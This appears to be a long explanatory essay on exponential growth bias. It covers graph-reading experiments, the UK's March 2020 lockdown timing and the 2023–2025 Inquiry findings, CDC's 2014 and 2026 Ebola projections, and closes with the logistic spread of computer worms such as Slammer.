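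*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment from April 2020 in which 122 volunteers saw the first 20 days of imaginary outbreaks and forecast the number of cases on day 30. With logarithmic graphs, forecasts were close to correct for outbreaks growing by an average of 31% a day, and too low for faster ones. For the fastest outbreaks, the worst forecasts came from linear graphs whose axis ran to 10,000, which makes the early curve look nearly flat. A graph would need such an axis if it also had to fit a more advanced epidemic. Hutzler and colleagues give the example of British cases in 2020 plotted beside Italy's.

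Romano, Sotis and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020). They showed about 2,000 Americans the country's COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April on either a linear or a logarithmic scale, and asked in which of two periods deaths had risen more. Their summary, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), reports that 84% answered correctly with the linear graph and 41% with the logarithmic one. Both groups' forecasts for the following week were too high, averaging 63,429 deaths with the linear graph and 71,250 with the logarithmic one, against a true number of 54,256. Growth was already slowing, and people who underestimate steady exponential growth can still forecast too high when it slows.

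Studies disagree about whether linear or logarithmic scales work better mostly because they set different tasks. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) gave 95 Lithuanian students the same graph of outbreaks in three countries, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale, and asked them both to read it and to predict from it. When students had to read off a number of cases, 86% were right with the linear scale and 42% with the logarithmic one. Many took a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 on the logarithmic scale to mean 500, when it meant about 300. When they had to predict which of two countries' outbreaks the third country's would come to resemble, 96% were right with the logarithmic scale and 60% with the linear one.

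A logarithmic graph is therefore useful for judging where an outbreak is heading but poor for judging its size. It also shows when growth slows, because the line bends. *Graphical Perception in a Pandemic* reports experiments with 300 people in which participants found it easier to spot a curve among straight lines than a straight line among curves.

There is less reason to think that the scale changes what people want governments to do. Romano and colleagues reported that it affected support for closing businesses and when people wanted them to reopen. But the two groups barely differed on either question until the analysis adjusted for other answers, including whether participants had understood the graph. Since the scale affected understanding, this adjustment could have created the difference. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*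 (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 2,500 Canadians and found that neither graph affected support for staying at home, even compared with no graph. More than half of the participants gave the highest possible level of support, which left little room for an increase.

### Whether correcting the error changes opinions

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, run in the second half of March 2020. In one, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average answers rose almost in a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 46%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. Lammers and colleagues connect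 this difference to President Trump's remarks playing down the virus, so the errors may have come from political messages as well as intuition.

In another study, some participants first read a short warning that American cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly imagine steady growth. They then judged the growth more accurately and supported social distancing more than those who had read nothing. The doubling time alone might have produced both effects.

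Their remaining study avoids this problem. All participants were told the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, and then forecast the number of cases 15 days later. Those who estimated the number for every third day along the way gave final figures 173% higher than those who answered in one step. They were also more supportive of distancing and a lockdown.

Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the exercise with 124 German students in November 2020. Students who worked in steps and received a hint to double the number every three days gave estimates 142% higher on average. Their approval of contact restrictions was about 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale, but their approval of compulsory masks, restaurant closures and partly remote schooling was not significantly higher. With four measures, the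 chance that at least one would appear significant by luck is almost one in five, if the tests are independent. Jäckle and Ettensperger suspect that 10 to 15% of the American participants clicked at random or didn't read the questions, which would have inflated their estimates. The improvement in forecasting is well supported, but the effect on political opinion is modest and uncertain.

Teaching has had mixed results. Schonger and Sele cite two studies in which it partly reduced the bias, including a field experiment on compound interest and pension contributions in China, and two in which it had almost no effect. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues gave their students two slides of explanation and then repeated the questions. Correct readings of the number of cases rose from 35% to 89% among computer science students with the logarithmic graph, but only from 50% to 58% among language students.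 The second round also used graphs with more labels and gridlines, which may account for some of the gain.

Schonger and Sele suggest that teachers also correct the belief that exponential growth is always fast. Someone who believes this may see a slow early rise and conclude that the growth is not exponential.

### What to show a minister

An adviser should do the compounding before the meeting and present the results with the doubling time. Jäckle and Ettensperger recommend giving a short sequence of weekly figures whenever a politician mentions exponential growth. For Schonger and Sele's scenario it would look like this:

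| | No measures (doubling every 3 days) | Measures (doubling every 8 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases after 1 week | 4,900 | 1,800 |
| Cases after 2 weeks | 25,000 | 3,300 |
| Cases after 3 weeks | 125,000 | 6,000 |
| Cases after 4 weeks | 630,000 | 11,000 |
| Day on which cases reach a million | 30 | 80 |

The two columns let the minister compare the options without having to imagine the difference. The adviser should add that if the measures take effect a week late, the country gains about 38 days instead of 50. A linear graph can show the present burden on hospitals, and a separate logarithmic graph with plenty of labels can show the trend.

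Stating the forecast only as the time to reach a given number of cases would hide how uncertain it is. If the doubling time could be anywhere from 3 to 5 days, the country will reach a million cases in 30 to 50 days, which sounds like a manageable range. But the number of cases on day 30 could be from 62,000 to a million. A minister planning hospital capacity needs both ranges.

None of these experiments tested such a briefing as a whole. Schonger and Sele measured accuracy, so we don't know whether hearing about 50 days gained makes people more willing to act than hearing about 985,000 cases avoided. Hearing about days gained might make them less willing, if they take it to mean that the measures only postpone the same epidemic. Romano and colleagues advised the media to show both scales if they would not use a linear one alone, but did not test the two together. Hutzler and colleagues argue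 that politicians will not rely on scientific advice that contradicts their gut feeling, and that better graphs could therefore influence decisions directly. However, their participants were volunteers recruited through social media, who had no decision to make.

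## The British government in March 2020

In March 2020, British ministers faced an epidemic that was doubling every few days. A public inquiry has since questioned them and their advisers about their response. The two most senior scientific advisers both testified that people in government had trouble understanding exponential growth. But the advisers had themselves underestimated how fast the epidemic was growing, and ministers also had unrelated reasons to hesitate.

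### From the first warning to lockdown

On 25 January 2020 Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, emailed two colleagues an estimate that he said his undergraduates could work out on a pocket calculator. The World Health Organization had reported that each patient infected about two others and that 4% of patients died. From these figures, Woolhouse estimated that half of Britain's population would catch the virus within a year or so, doubling the country's death rate and overwhelming the health system. He stressed that this was a central estimate, not a worst case. One of the recipients, Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London, replied that he had said the same the night before to Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. Vallance and Whitty jointly chaired the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which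 advised ministers during the pandemic.

Counsel asked Vallance about this email when he gave evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). He said the numbers had not surprised him, but that nobody knew in January whether the virus would spread out of control beyond China. Governments had managed to contain SARS and MERS, two earlier coronaviruses. He was unsure whether an epidemic would start in Britain, and a better understanding of exponential growth would not have resolved that uncertainty.

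In February the government aimed to slow the spread enough to keep the epidemic from overwhelming the National Health Service (NHS). Ferguson's modeling suggested that people would have to cut their contacts by 75%. Officials at a mid-February planning exercise discussed the prospect that a large epidemic would exceed hospital capacity. The modelers needed detailed figures on hospital beds to work out when measures had to begin, but they struggled to get them. On 27 February Vallance wrote that he had been pressing the NHS about its modeling for about ten days.

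By about 12 March, the official count was 590 cases and 10 deaths. The next day, new data from hospitals and from surveillance of pneumonia patients showed that the virus was far more widespread than SAGE had thought. Over the following weekend, Vallance argued for much stricter measures. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the government introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March that included self-isolation, household quarantine and social distancing. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, announced a mandatory lockdown in a television address on 23 March. According to the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*, 27 million people watched it.

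### What people in government understood

In his evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Whitty said people could not picture how such small numbers would become very large ones extremely quickly. If 590 cases double every three days, they reach about 600,000 in 30 days. He described a "relatively widespread lack of understanding" and said repeatedly that it was not one person's failing. Johnson's adviser Dominic Cummings and many others had realized by then where the epidemic was heading, but not everybody in Downing Street had.

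Whitty also told the Inquiry that this surprised him, because so many politicians and officials had trained in economics. It is less surprising given that Levy and Tasoff found accuracy was unrelated to education.

Vallance wrote private notes in the evenings to clear his head, and didn't reread them until the Inquiry asked for them. In one he wrote that Johnson had struggled with the concept of doubling times and "just couldn't get it." In others he wrote that Johnson found relative and absolute risk almost impossible to understand, and was shocked by graphs that officials had shown him six hours earlier. Vallance told the Inquiry that Johnson had given up science at 15 and would readily admit it was not his strength.

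But Vallance did not think Johnson was unusual. He described a call with other European science advisers in which one said that their country's leader had enormous problems with exponential curves. Everyone burst out laughing because, Vallance said, it was true in every country. He linked the problem to recruitment. A review he had helped to lead before the pandemic found that only 10% of entrants to the civil service's fast-track graduate program had a degree in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or medicine.

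This is about as close as anyone has come to direct evidence of exponential growth bias in national leaders, but it is weak evidence about March 2020. The entry on doubling times is among notes from the summer, months after the lockdown decision. Vallance did not write daily notes in the first weeks of the year and reconstructed that period later. His entry for January quotes Johnson as saying that his gut told him it would be fine, which shows optimism but not necessarily a mistake about compounding. Vallance also thought that Johnson sometimes pretended to misunderstand in order to test what people really believed. Both advisers also had an interest in defending the advice they had given.

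Some people in government made a different mistake. Whitty said they thought the infection would pass through the population quickly and then be over. They were right that an epidemic eventually stops growing, but had not thought through how many people would be infected first. Whitty estimated that, even if infection gave lifelong immunity, around 80% of the population would have to catch the virus before it stopped spreading, and about 1% of those infected would die. In a country of 67 million, that comes to more than half a million deaths. Whitty recalled that fewer than 20% had caught it by the end of June, after what he called an appalling first wave.

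### The advisers' estimate of the doubling time

SAGE's estimate of the doubling time in mid-March was wrong, so even an official who fully understood compounding could have been far too relaxed. Its advisers first put the doubling time at about five to seven days, and later at about three. Pellis and colleagues' analysis of European case counts supports the shorter figure for the period before strict measures.

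A week's delay multiplies infections by 2.2 if they double every six days and by 5 if they double every three, according to the delay formula. Waiting a week for better data therefore led to far more infections than ministers had reason to expect.

Accounts differ on when SAGE corrected its estimate of the doubling time. Vallance told a parliamentary committee in July 2020 that the modelers had seen the doubling time fall to three days in the middle of March, and that SAGE had then advised, on 16 or 18 March, bringing in the remaining measures. He similarly told the Inquiry that data arriving on 13 March showed the epidemic accelerating faster than anyone had expected. But SAGE recorded in its minutes of 16 March that cases might be doubling every five to six days. It did not record a shorter figure until 23 March, the day of the lockdown, when it put the doubling time for intensive-care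 patients at three to four days.

Both versions could be partly true. A separate group of modelers reported to SAGE, and its members may have noticed the faster growth several days before SAGE adopted it. But the minutes are the better guide to what ministers believed. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 21 November 2023* (2023), Whitty explained that once SAGE had agreed its minutes, he and Vallance presented SAGE's position to ministers rather than their own views.

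In the minutes of 16 March, SAGE also advised introducing more social distancing as soon as possible. It called for faster action because of the number of cases, while it still believed in the slower doubling time.

### Undetected cases

Britain could test few people in early March, so the official count missed most infections. The Inquiry found that by 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than previously estimated. Vallance attributed the higher number partly to travelers returning from Spain, France and Italy around the half-term school holiday in February. They brought the virus into many parts of the country at once, while most people had expected it to come from China.

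Undercounting cases and overestimating the doubling time both lead forecasters to underestimate an epidemic. If officials know about only one case in four, they are two doublings behind, and they stay two doublings behind as long as that proportion doesn't change. The error from a wrong doubling time, however, grows with every week of the forecast.

Suppose hospitals could cope with 100 times the number of known cases. The table shows how many days would remain before the epidemic exceeded their capacity. The hundredfold margin and the undercount are invented for illustration.

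| Doubling time | Days left if officials know of every case | Days left if they know of one case in four |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 40 | 28 |
| 3 days | 20 | 14 |

An adviser who trusted the official count and the longer doubling time would have believed there were 40 days left when there were 14. New measures typically took at least nine days to affect case counts, so the adviser would have thought the government had a month to decide when it had five days.

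Exponential growth bias alone would cause a slightly smaller error. Someone with the median accuracy in Levy and Tasoff's experiment, given complete data and the correct doubling time, would expect hospitals to last about 32 days instead of 20. With SAGE's estimated doubling time of six days, the same person would expect them to last about nine weeks.

Vallance blamed the delay on bad data and on a scientific error, the belief that advisers could choose the right moment to act. SAGE had spent February working out which measures would be needed and had tried to time them precisely. He told the Inquiry that this focus on timing was wrong and that the lesson was to "go early." When infections double every three days, a small mistake about the starting point uses up most of the time available to act.

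### Reasons to wait

Acting early also had drawbacks, and much of the argument in Downing Street was about them. Whitty worried that starting too soon would cause harm through isolation, disrupted health care and poverty, and he said people might tire of restrictions. Vallance, who wanted to move faster, later called Whitty "a delayer" in his notes. Whitty told the Inquiry that the differences between them had been extremely small. Vallance called Whitty's concern legitimate. He said the measures were certain to do harm and nobody knew exactly how many were needed to stop the spread.

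Ministers were weighing the same costs. On 16 March Vallance suggested that the government might have to lock down London, where the epidemic was furthest ahead. Others at the meeting clearly rejected the idea, and Vallance recalled that the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, did not look pleased. Vallance thought this concern for the economy was proper, since it depended so heavily on London. He had asked several times what level of infections or deaths the government was prepared to accept, and nobody would give him a number. Without that number, modelers could not calculate a deadline for action even with perfect data.

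Officials objected to how Vallance delivered his warning. After he called for much stricter measures at a meeting on Sunday 15 March, he heard that the cabinet secretary and the top official at the health department were "incandescent" with rage. The health department official told him he should have raised the matter through the proper process. Such a reaction could discourage future advisers from speaking up, though Vallance still proposed a London lockdown the next day.

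The government also took time to turn its decision into law. Vallance believed that it had accepted the need for a lockdown in principle over the weekend of 14 and 15 March. On his account, most of the following week went into legal and practical preparation that officials could have done in February, when SAGE was already describing the measures. This slow preparation compounded the late decision. If infections double every three days, a week's delay lets the epidemic grow by the same amount whether officials spend it drafting rules or doubting the forecast.

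The security service MI5 acted sooner. Vallance said that Andrew Parker, its head at the time, heard SAGE's warnings in early February and took precautions there. Parker did not need a better estimate of the doubling time to do this. But preparing one agency is much less disruptive than closing a country's schools and businesses, so his example does not prove that ministers would have acted in February if they had understood the warnings as well as he did.

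The autumn of 2020 better indicates how much the costs mattered. By September the government had far better data, knew how dangerous the virus was and had seen that restrictions worked, but it still waited. The Inquiry concluded that a short lockdown in late September or early October could have shortened or possibly avoided the second English lockdown, which began on 5 November. Scotland introduced strict local measures quickly that autumn, and its cases grew more gradually. Vallance pointed out that infections and deaths were orders of magnitude higher at some of the later decisions than in March. A wrong doubling time and undetected cases cannot explain much of this second delay.

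The remaining explanations are a failure to grasp compounding and a reluctance to accept restrictions, and Vallance's notes from September contain signs of both. Johnson asked whether the whole thing was a mirage and the curves would follow a natural pattern whatever the government did. On another day he returned from a memorial service upset at seeing everyone in masks, began to challenge the numbers and said that the growth was not exponential. He may have misunderstood the graphs. He may also have hated the restrictions and looked for reasons to doubt the forecasts used to justify them. An observer's diary is not enough to separate these explanations.

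### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The Inquiry published its findings on these decisions in the *Module 2 Report* on 20 November 2025. In the accompanying statement, Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the Inquiry, summed up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late." She called February 2020 a lost month. She found that by 23 March the governments had no real choice but to lock down, and that this was the result of their own failures. If they had introduced the advisory restrictions of 16 March sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. She said the evidence suggested that if the lockdown had begun a week earlier, England would have had 48% fewer deaths in the first wave, or about 23,000 fewer by 1 July.

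The 48% comes from Ferguson's evidence and from a 2021 study by Knock and colleagues in *Science Translational Medicine*. They fitted a model of transmission to English data on infections, hospital patients and deaths, then reran it with earlier restrictions. Estimated deaths in the first wave fell from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% range 15,900 to 38,400). If the model's assumptions are right, an earlier start would have prevented between 10,000 and 33,000 deaths.

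Hallett's report included this uncertainty, but its executive summary stated that modeling "has established" the reduction. In February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* criticized that wording as overconfident. The regulator also confirmed with Ferguson that the modeled scenario moved the lockdown from 23 to 16 March, as the summary implied, but also moved the advisory measures from 16 to 9 March.

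The Inquiry's secretary accepted in his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that "established" was too definitive. He maintained that Hallett had relied on all the evidence, which showed a consensus for locking down a week earlier, and had used the model only as an illustration. He added that the published study had not made clear how it treated voluntary measures, and that the clarification did not change the Inquiry's position.

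An estimated 23,000 deaths resulted from running the whole sequence of measures a week late. That number does not measure the effect of choosing advice over a lockdown on 16 March, because the advisory measures were already a week late by then. To prevent all of those deaths, the government would have had to act on 9 March, four days before the data of 13 March arrived, when SAGE still believed in the longer doubling time. Vallance agreed that the lockdown came a week too late, but found it difficult to imagine the decision coming more than a few days before that weekend. Some of the 23,000 deaths are therefore better explained by missing data and a wrong estimate than by a failure to act on good advice.

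*Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026), published by GB News, reports broader objections from two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson. They argued that the model depends on untestable assumptions, such as how people would have responded to earlier restrictions. They also said that it mixes the effect of the law with that of voluntary changes in behavior, since many people were already traveling less and seeing fewer others before 23 March. The regulator's letter supports this second point. They were mistaken in claiming that the work was not a peer-reviewed study in a scientific journal, because it was published in *Science Translational Medicine*, a peer-reviewed journal.

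They also objected that a scenario describes what might happen under certain conditions and is not a prediction. This is a fair criticism of the word "established." But any claim about what an earlier lockdown would have done depends on a hypothetical scenario, so the same objection applies to the claim that it would have made no difference.

An article in UnHerd (2025) called the estimate "simply not credible." It cited a review of many studies in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average, and a study in the journal *Health Economics* which found that countries that acted earlier did not have lower excess deaths. The second finding is more relevant because it concerns timing, but it is hard to interpret. Governments may lock down early because their epidemics are growing quickly, which would hide some of the benefit of acting early.

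Given how doubling works, a reduction of about half looks less surprising than the article suggests. Ending unchecked growth a week earlier would cut infections by 55% if they doubled every six days, and by 80% if they doubled every three. The estimate of 48% is lower than either. There is still dispute over how far the restrictions themselves ended the growth. If people would have stayed at home anyway, passing the law a week earlier would have saved few lives, though persuading people to change their behavior a week earlier could still have saved many. The model combined these two effects.

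## The Ebola forecast of September 2014

Government scientists can also forecast too much growth. On 26 September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected that, if neither the response nor people's behavior changed, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 Ebola cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million counting unreported ones. *West Africa* (2015), a US fact sheet dated 21 January, lists 8,478 reported cases in Liberia and 10,340 in Sierra Leone. The lower projection was 29 times the combined total of 18,818. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2016) eventually counted 28,616 cases and 11,310 deaths in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea.

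### How the modelers reached 1.4 million

*Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) used a spreadsheet model called EbolaResponse. Simulated patients incubate the virus for about six days and are then infectious for another six, including the time before burial. The number of people they infect depends on where they receive care.

| Where the patient is | People infected per patient | Share of patients, late August | Share in the isolation scenario |
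|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital or Ebola treatment unit | 0.12 | 10% | 25% |
| Home or community setting with precautions and safe burial | 0.18 | 8% | 45% |
| Home without effective isolation | 1.8 | 82% | 30% |
| Average number infected per patient | | 1.5 | 0.65 |

The averages in the bottom row can be calculated from the other figures. An epidemic grows when the average is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. In the isolation scenario, 70% of Liberian patients are in one of the two safer settings by late December, and cases fall about as fast as they had risen. On these figures, isolating just under half of patients would be enough to stop the growth.

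Meltzer and colleagues also calculated how delay would affect the peak in new cases. If a three-month expansion of treatment units began on 23 September, new cases would peak at 1,335 a day. If it began a month later, the peak would be 4,178 a day, about three times as high. The delay formula also gives a tripling for a one-month delay when the doubling time is 19 days.

The forecast of 550,000 cases came from assuming that growth would continue at its August rate. Reported cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone. The two countries had reported 2,667 cases by 28 August, when the data ended. Reaching 550,000 in the remaining 145 days takes 7.7 doublings, or one every 19 days.

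Almost all of the projected cases were in Liberia, where the result depended heavily on the exact doubling time. Starting from 1,550 cases, doubling every 20 days gives 236,000 by the target date, while doubling every 15 days gives 1.26 million. CDC's headline figures did not reflect this fivefold range. The model included a ceiling, as logistic growth does, but it was the country's whole population, so it had little effect until 40 to 50% of people had caught the disease.

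To estimate unreported cases, Meltzer and colleagues compared the number of hospital beds in use with their model's estimate. The model estimated that patients occupied 143 beds in Liberia on 28 August, while experts put the number at 320. The ratio is 2.2, but the modelers used a correction factor of about 2.5 for both countries. According to *What Factors Might Have Led to the Emergence of Ebola*, WHO estimated in late August that there were two to four times as many cases as reported, a range that includes 2.5.

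CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (January 2015) lowered the multiplier for unreported cases to 1.5 for Liberia and 2.0 for Sierra Leone because reporting had improved. These multipliers give an estimate of about 33,000 reported and unreported cases in the two countries by the target date. The projection of 1.4 million was about 42 times that number, mostly because it assumed that cases would keep doubling.

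### Too high for Liberia, too low for Sierra Leone

The projection for Liberia was close to the reported count at first but soon far too high. The table combines figures from the original report, CDC's update and *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (Washington and Meltzer, 2015).

| Date in 2014 | Projected cases in Liberia | Reported cases | Projected ÷ reported |
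|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | 2,618 | 2,407 | 1.1 |
| 31 October | 23,000 | 6,525 | 3.5 |
| 27 December | 226,000 | 8,012 | 28 |

For Sierra Leone, the modelers projected about 7,600 cases by 27 December, and the country reported 9,409. The projection is hard to defend as a picture of what would happen without further action, because Sierra Leone received more help and still exceeded it. Better reporting could explain the difference. If officials went from recording one case in 2.5 to one in 2, the same epidemic would produce about 9,500 reports instead of 7,600. But then the true number of cases would have matched the projection despite the extra help, so either that help had achieved little by December or the projection was too low.

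### Why the epidemic slowed

Reported Ebola cases came to about 0.2% of Liberia's population, so the country as a whole did not run out of people to infect. The virus can still run out of people locally, because it spreads through contact with body fluids and patients mostly infect relatives and caregivers, who often share the same contacts. *Understanding Ebola* lists three estimates of how many people each patient in Sierra Leone would infect in a population without immunity or control measures: 2.53, 2.02 and 1.4. The lowest comes from a model with clustered contacts instead of random mixing. This suggests that clustering matters, but it does not show how much of the later slowdown it caused.

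People also changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. In allAfrica's *Delayed International Support Has Hampered Efforts to Contain and Treat Ebola* (2026), a doctor who served in Sierra Leone recalls families burying relatives in secret despite official warnings. Working with families to make burials safer helped, while repeating the warnings did not.

Washington and Meltzer used the EbolaResponse model to estimate the effects of isolation in Liberia between 23 September and 31 October 2014. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, summarize the results:

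- Treating about 20% of patients in Ebola treatment units prevented 2,244 cases.
- Caring for 35% in safer community settings, with safe burials, prevented 4,487.
- The two together prevented 9,097, which is more than the sum of their separate effects, probably because an epidemic with neither measure would have grown faster than one with either.

The 9,097 cases equal a little over half of the gap between the 23,000 cases projected by 31 October and the 6,525 reported. This comparison is rough because the analysis began in late September and the projection in late August. The estimates also depend on the model's assumption that isolated patients infect few people, so they cannot confirm that isolation caused the decline. They do not separate the effects of safe burials from those of home care, or the effects of foreign aid from those of Liberians' own efforts.

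Other evidence on the causes is hard to reconcile. In the contact-network simulation in *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic*, the density of contacts fell by about 19% in both Liberia and Sierra Leone between early summer and late 2014. Yet the average number of people infected by each patient fell below 1 only in Liberia and stayed around 1.9 in Sierra Leone, so fewer contacts cannot be the whole explanation. The simulation also puts Liberia's average above 2.3 until mid-October, although CDC's weekly case counts there peaked in mid-September.

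*Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone* (Camacho, Kucharski and colleagues, 2015) describes cases exceeding the capacity of treatment centers in the autumn, then declining in many areas during December as new beds opened. Health ministries were also expanding public education, so the new beds may explain only part of the decline.

### A warning that worked, or a curve extended too far

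CDC defends the projection as conditional and says it helped to prevent the outcome it described. CDC wrote in the original report that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as governments carried out the measures they had promised. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) explained that the first estimates were of what could happen if nothing were done. *Ebola in West Africa*, CDC's account of its own role, calls the model "key to increasing the speed and scale" of the response. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues report that donors had given about $155 million early in the response and $2.2 billion by March 2015. If the model influenced them, this is a case of policymakers acting on an exponential forecast.

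The published forecast deserves only limited credit for slowing the epidemic, because it came after weekly cases in Liberia had peaked at about 600 in mid-September and after the United States and international organizations had announced more aid. CDC had been using its models internally since early September, so they may have influenced those commitments, but aid promised in September could hardly have stopped cases from rising that same month. The warning had more time to help in Sierra Leone, where weekly cases peaked in November.

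The main objection to the forecast is that the modelers extended the curve further than their own data justified. They acknowledged that projections of about three months might be more appropriate, because people might change how they cared for patients or buried the dead, but they published a figure for almost five months ahead. A shorter horizon would have reduced the error but not removed it, since the projection for Liberia was already 3.5 times too high after two months.

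In *Estimating the Reproduction Number of Ebola Virus (EBOV) During the 2014 Outbreak*, Althaus (2014) found no decline in transmission in Liberia by the end of August. He also found that each patient in Sierra Leone might have been infecting only about one other person by July. Cases in Sierra Leone then rose sharply between August and November, so a forecaster who trusted early signs of a slowdown would have made the opposite mistake of forecasting too few cases.

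Other modelers also struggled. In October, *Modeling the Impact of Interventions on an Epidemic of Ebola* forecast that the epidemic would not peak by the end of the year and concluded that better contact tracing and infection control would not be enough to halt it. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review of 66 modeling studies by Chretien and colleagues, found that most forecasts were much too high, though some approaches did better. The model in *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia*, also from October, took an alternative approach, allowing the rates of hospitalization and safe burial to change during the forecast.

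The final case count is not a reliable test of CDC's projection, because CDC described what would happen if nothing changed, and a great deal changed. A low count was therefore likely whether the projection was correct or ten times too high. The disputed modeling of what would have happened if Britain had locked down earlier cannot be checked against real events either.

The model's prediction of how cases would decline is easier to test. It implied that once enough patients were isolated, cases would fall about as fast as they had risen. WHO's *Ebola response roadmap* (2015) reported that new cases in Liberia were halving every two weeks by January, slightly faster than they had doubled in August. The model was therefore a reasonable guide to how the epidemic could end, which supported the case for acting quickly. The 1.4 million figure added little to that case, because it assumed that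 cases would keep growing for months with no response from the people at risk.

### What a false alarm costs the next time

An overestimate can waste money on unneeded beds and make officials less willing to believe the next warning. Officials have reason to fear overreacting. Critics accused WHO of overreacting to the 2009 swine flu pandemic and then of responding too slowly to Ebola in West Africa.

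Some false alarms are worth accepting. Preparing is worthwhile on average when the chance that a warning is right exceeds the cost of preparation divided by the loss it would prevent. If preparation costs a twentieth of that loss, a government should act even on warnings that are right only one time in ten. But officials who remember several apparent false alarms may put the chance that a new warning is right below one in twenty and wait for confirmation while cases double. Successful warnings can add to these apparent false alarms, because a prevented disaster can look the same as one that was never going to happen.

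CDC presented its projections differently during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda in 2026. *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026) covered only three months and gave probabilities instead of a single number. Assuming 50 deaths by 24 May, it estimated a 65% chance of at least 20,000 cases by 22 August if health workers isolated 20% of patients. The chance fell to 17% if they isolated 50% and to 1% if they isolated 70%. The paper did not estimate how likely each level of isolation was, and it again left out changes in behavior, which could make the projections too high.

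AP's *Ebola outbreak in Central Africa could reach 20,000 cases* (2026) returned to the 2014 forecast, noting that some of CDC's earlier modeling "proved to be way off." Jennifer Nuzzo, who directs Brown University's Pandemic Center, told AP that the Central African outbreak was on a dangerous trajectory but that she wouldn't read too much into the specific numbers, because the data were limited.

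WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 5,794 confirmed cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 26 August. That is far below 20,000, although the projections also covered undiagnosed cases. But it is 16 times the 363 cases confirmed there by 2 June, so the total doubled four times in 12 weeks. An official who had dismissed the warning because of the 2014 forecast would have been badly wrong.

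Growth then became roughly linear, at 400 to 500 new cases a week, and WHO had counted 12,550 cases by 2 December. Responders had controlled most of the early centers of the outbreak while it spread to new areas, according to a joint statement by international agencies in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026). A steady national total of new cases can therefore hide local outbreaks that are still growing exponentially.

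It is unclear whether memories of 2014 weakened the response. Boston 25 News' *Experts warn of wider spread as Ebola outbreak reaches plateau* lists armed conflict, gaps in the health system, mistrust, misinformation and foreign aid cuts among the obstacles. Health workers also first tested for a different Ebola virus. These problems could explain a slow response even if every official had believed the CDC's projections.

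## Computer worms and AI-assisted hacking

A computer worm is a program that spreads across a network by copying itself from one machine to another. The Ebola virus also spreads by copying itself, but the number of machines infected by the fastest worm of the early 2000s doubled within seconds, which left nobody time to respond once it had started. AI systems' hacking ability is also improving exponentially, but with a doubling time of months, which leaves governments much more time to act.

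### How random scanning leads to logistic growth

The best-measured computer worms spread by random scanning, in which an infected machine tries internet addresses at random. Most attempts fail because the address is unused or the machine there lacks the flaw the worm exploits. When an attempt succeeds, the newly infected machine starts scanning too.

Let a be the fraction of vulnerable machines already infected, and suppose that each infected machine initially infects K others per minute. As the worm spreads, more of its attempts reach machines that it has already infected, so the rate for each machine falls to K × (1 − a). The infected fraction therefore grows according to

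da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

This is the logistic equation again, with the number of vulnerable machines as the ceiling. The growth rate, K, is the number of addresses a machine scans per minute multiplied by the share of all addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. Fixing half of those machines in advance halves the ceiling and doubles the doubling time, because each attempt is half as likely to succeed.

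### Slammer

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft database software. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, which is a minimum because their monitors could not detect every infected machine.

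Sixteen doublings turn one infected machine into 65,536 in 2 minutes and 16 seconds. Under the logistic equation, the worm would infect 90% of 75,000 vulnerable machines in about 2 minutes and 45 seconds. The real worm may have taken longer, because after about three minutes it had clogged so many networks that it could not scan any faster.

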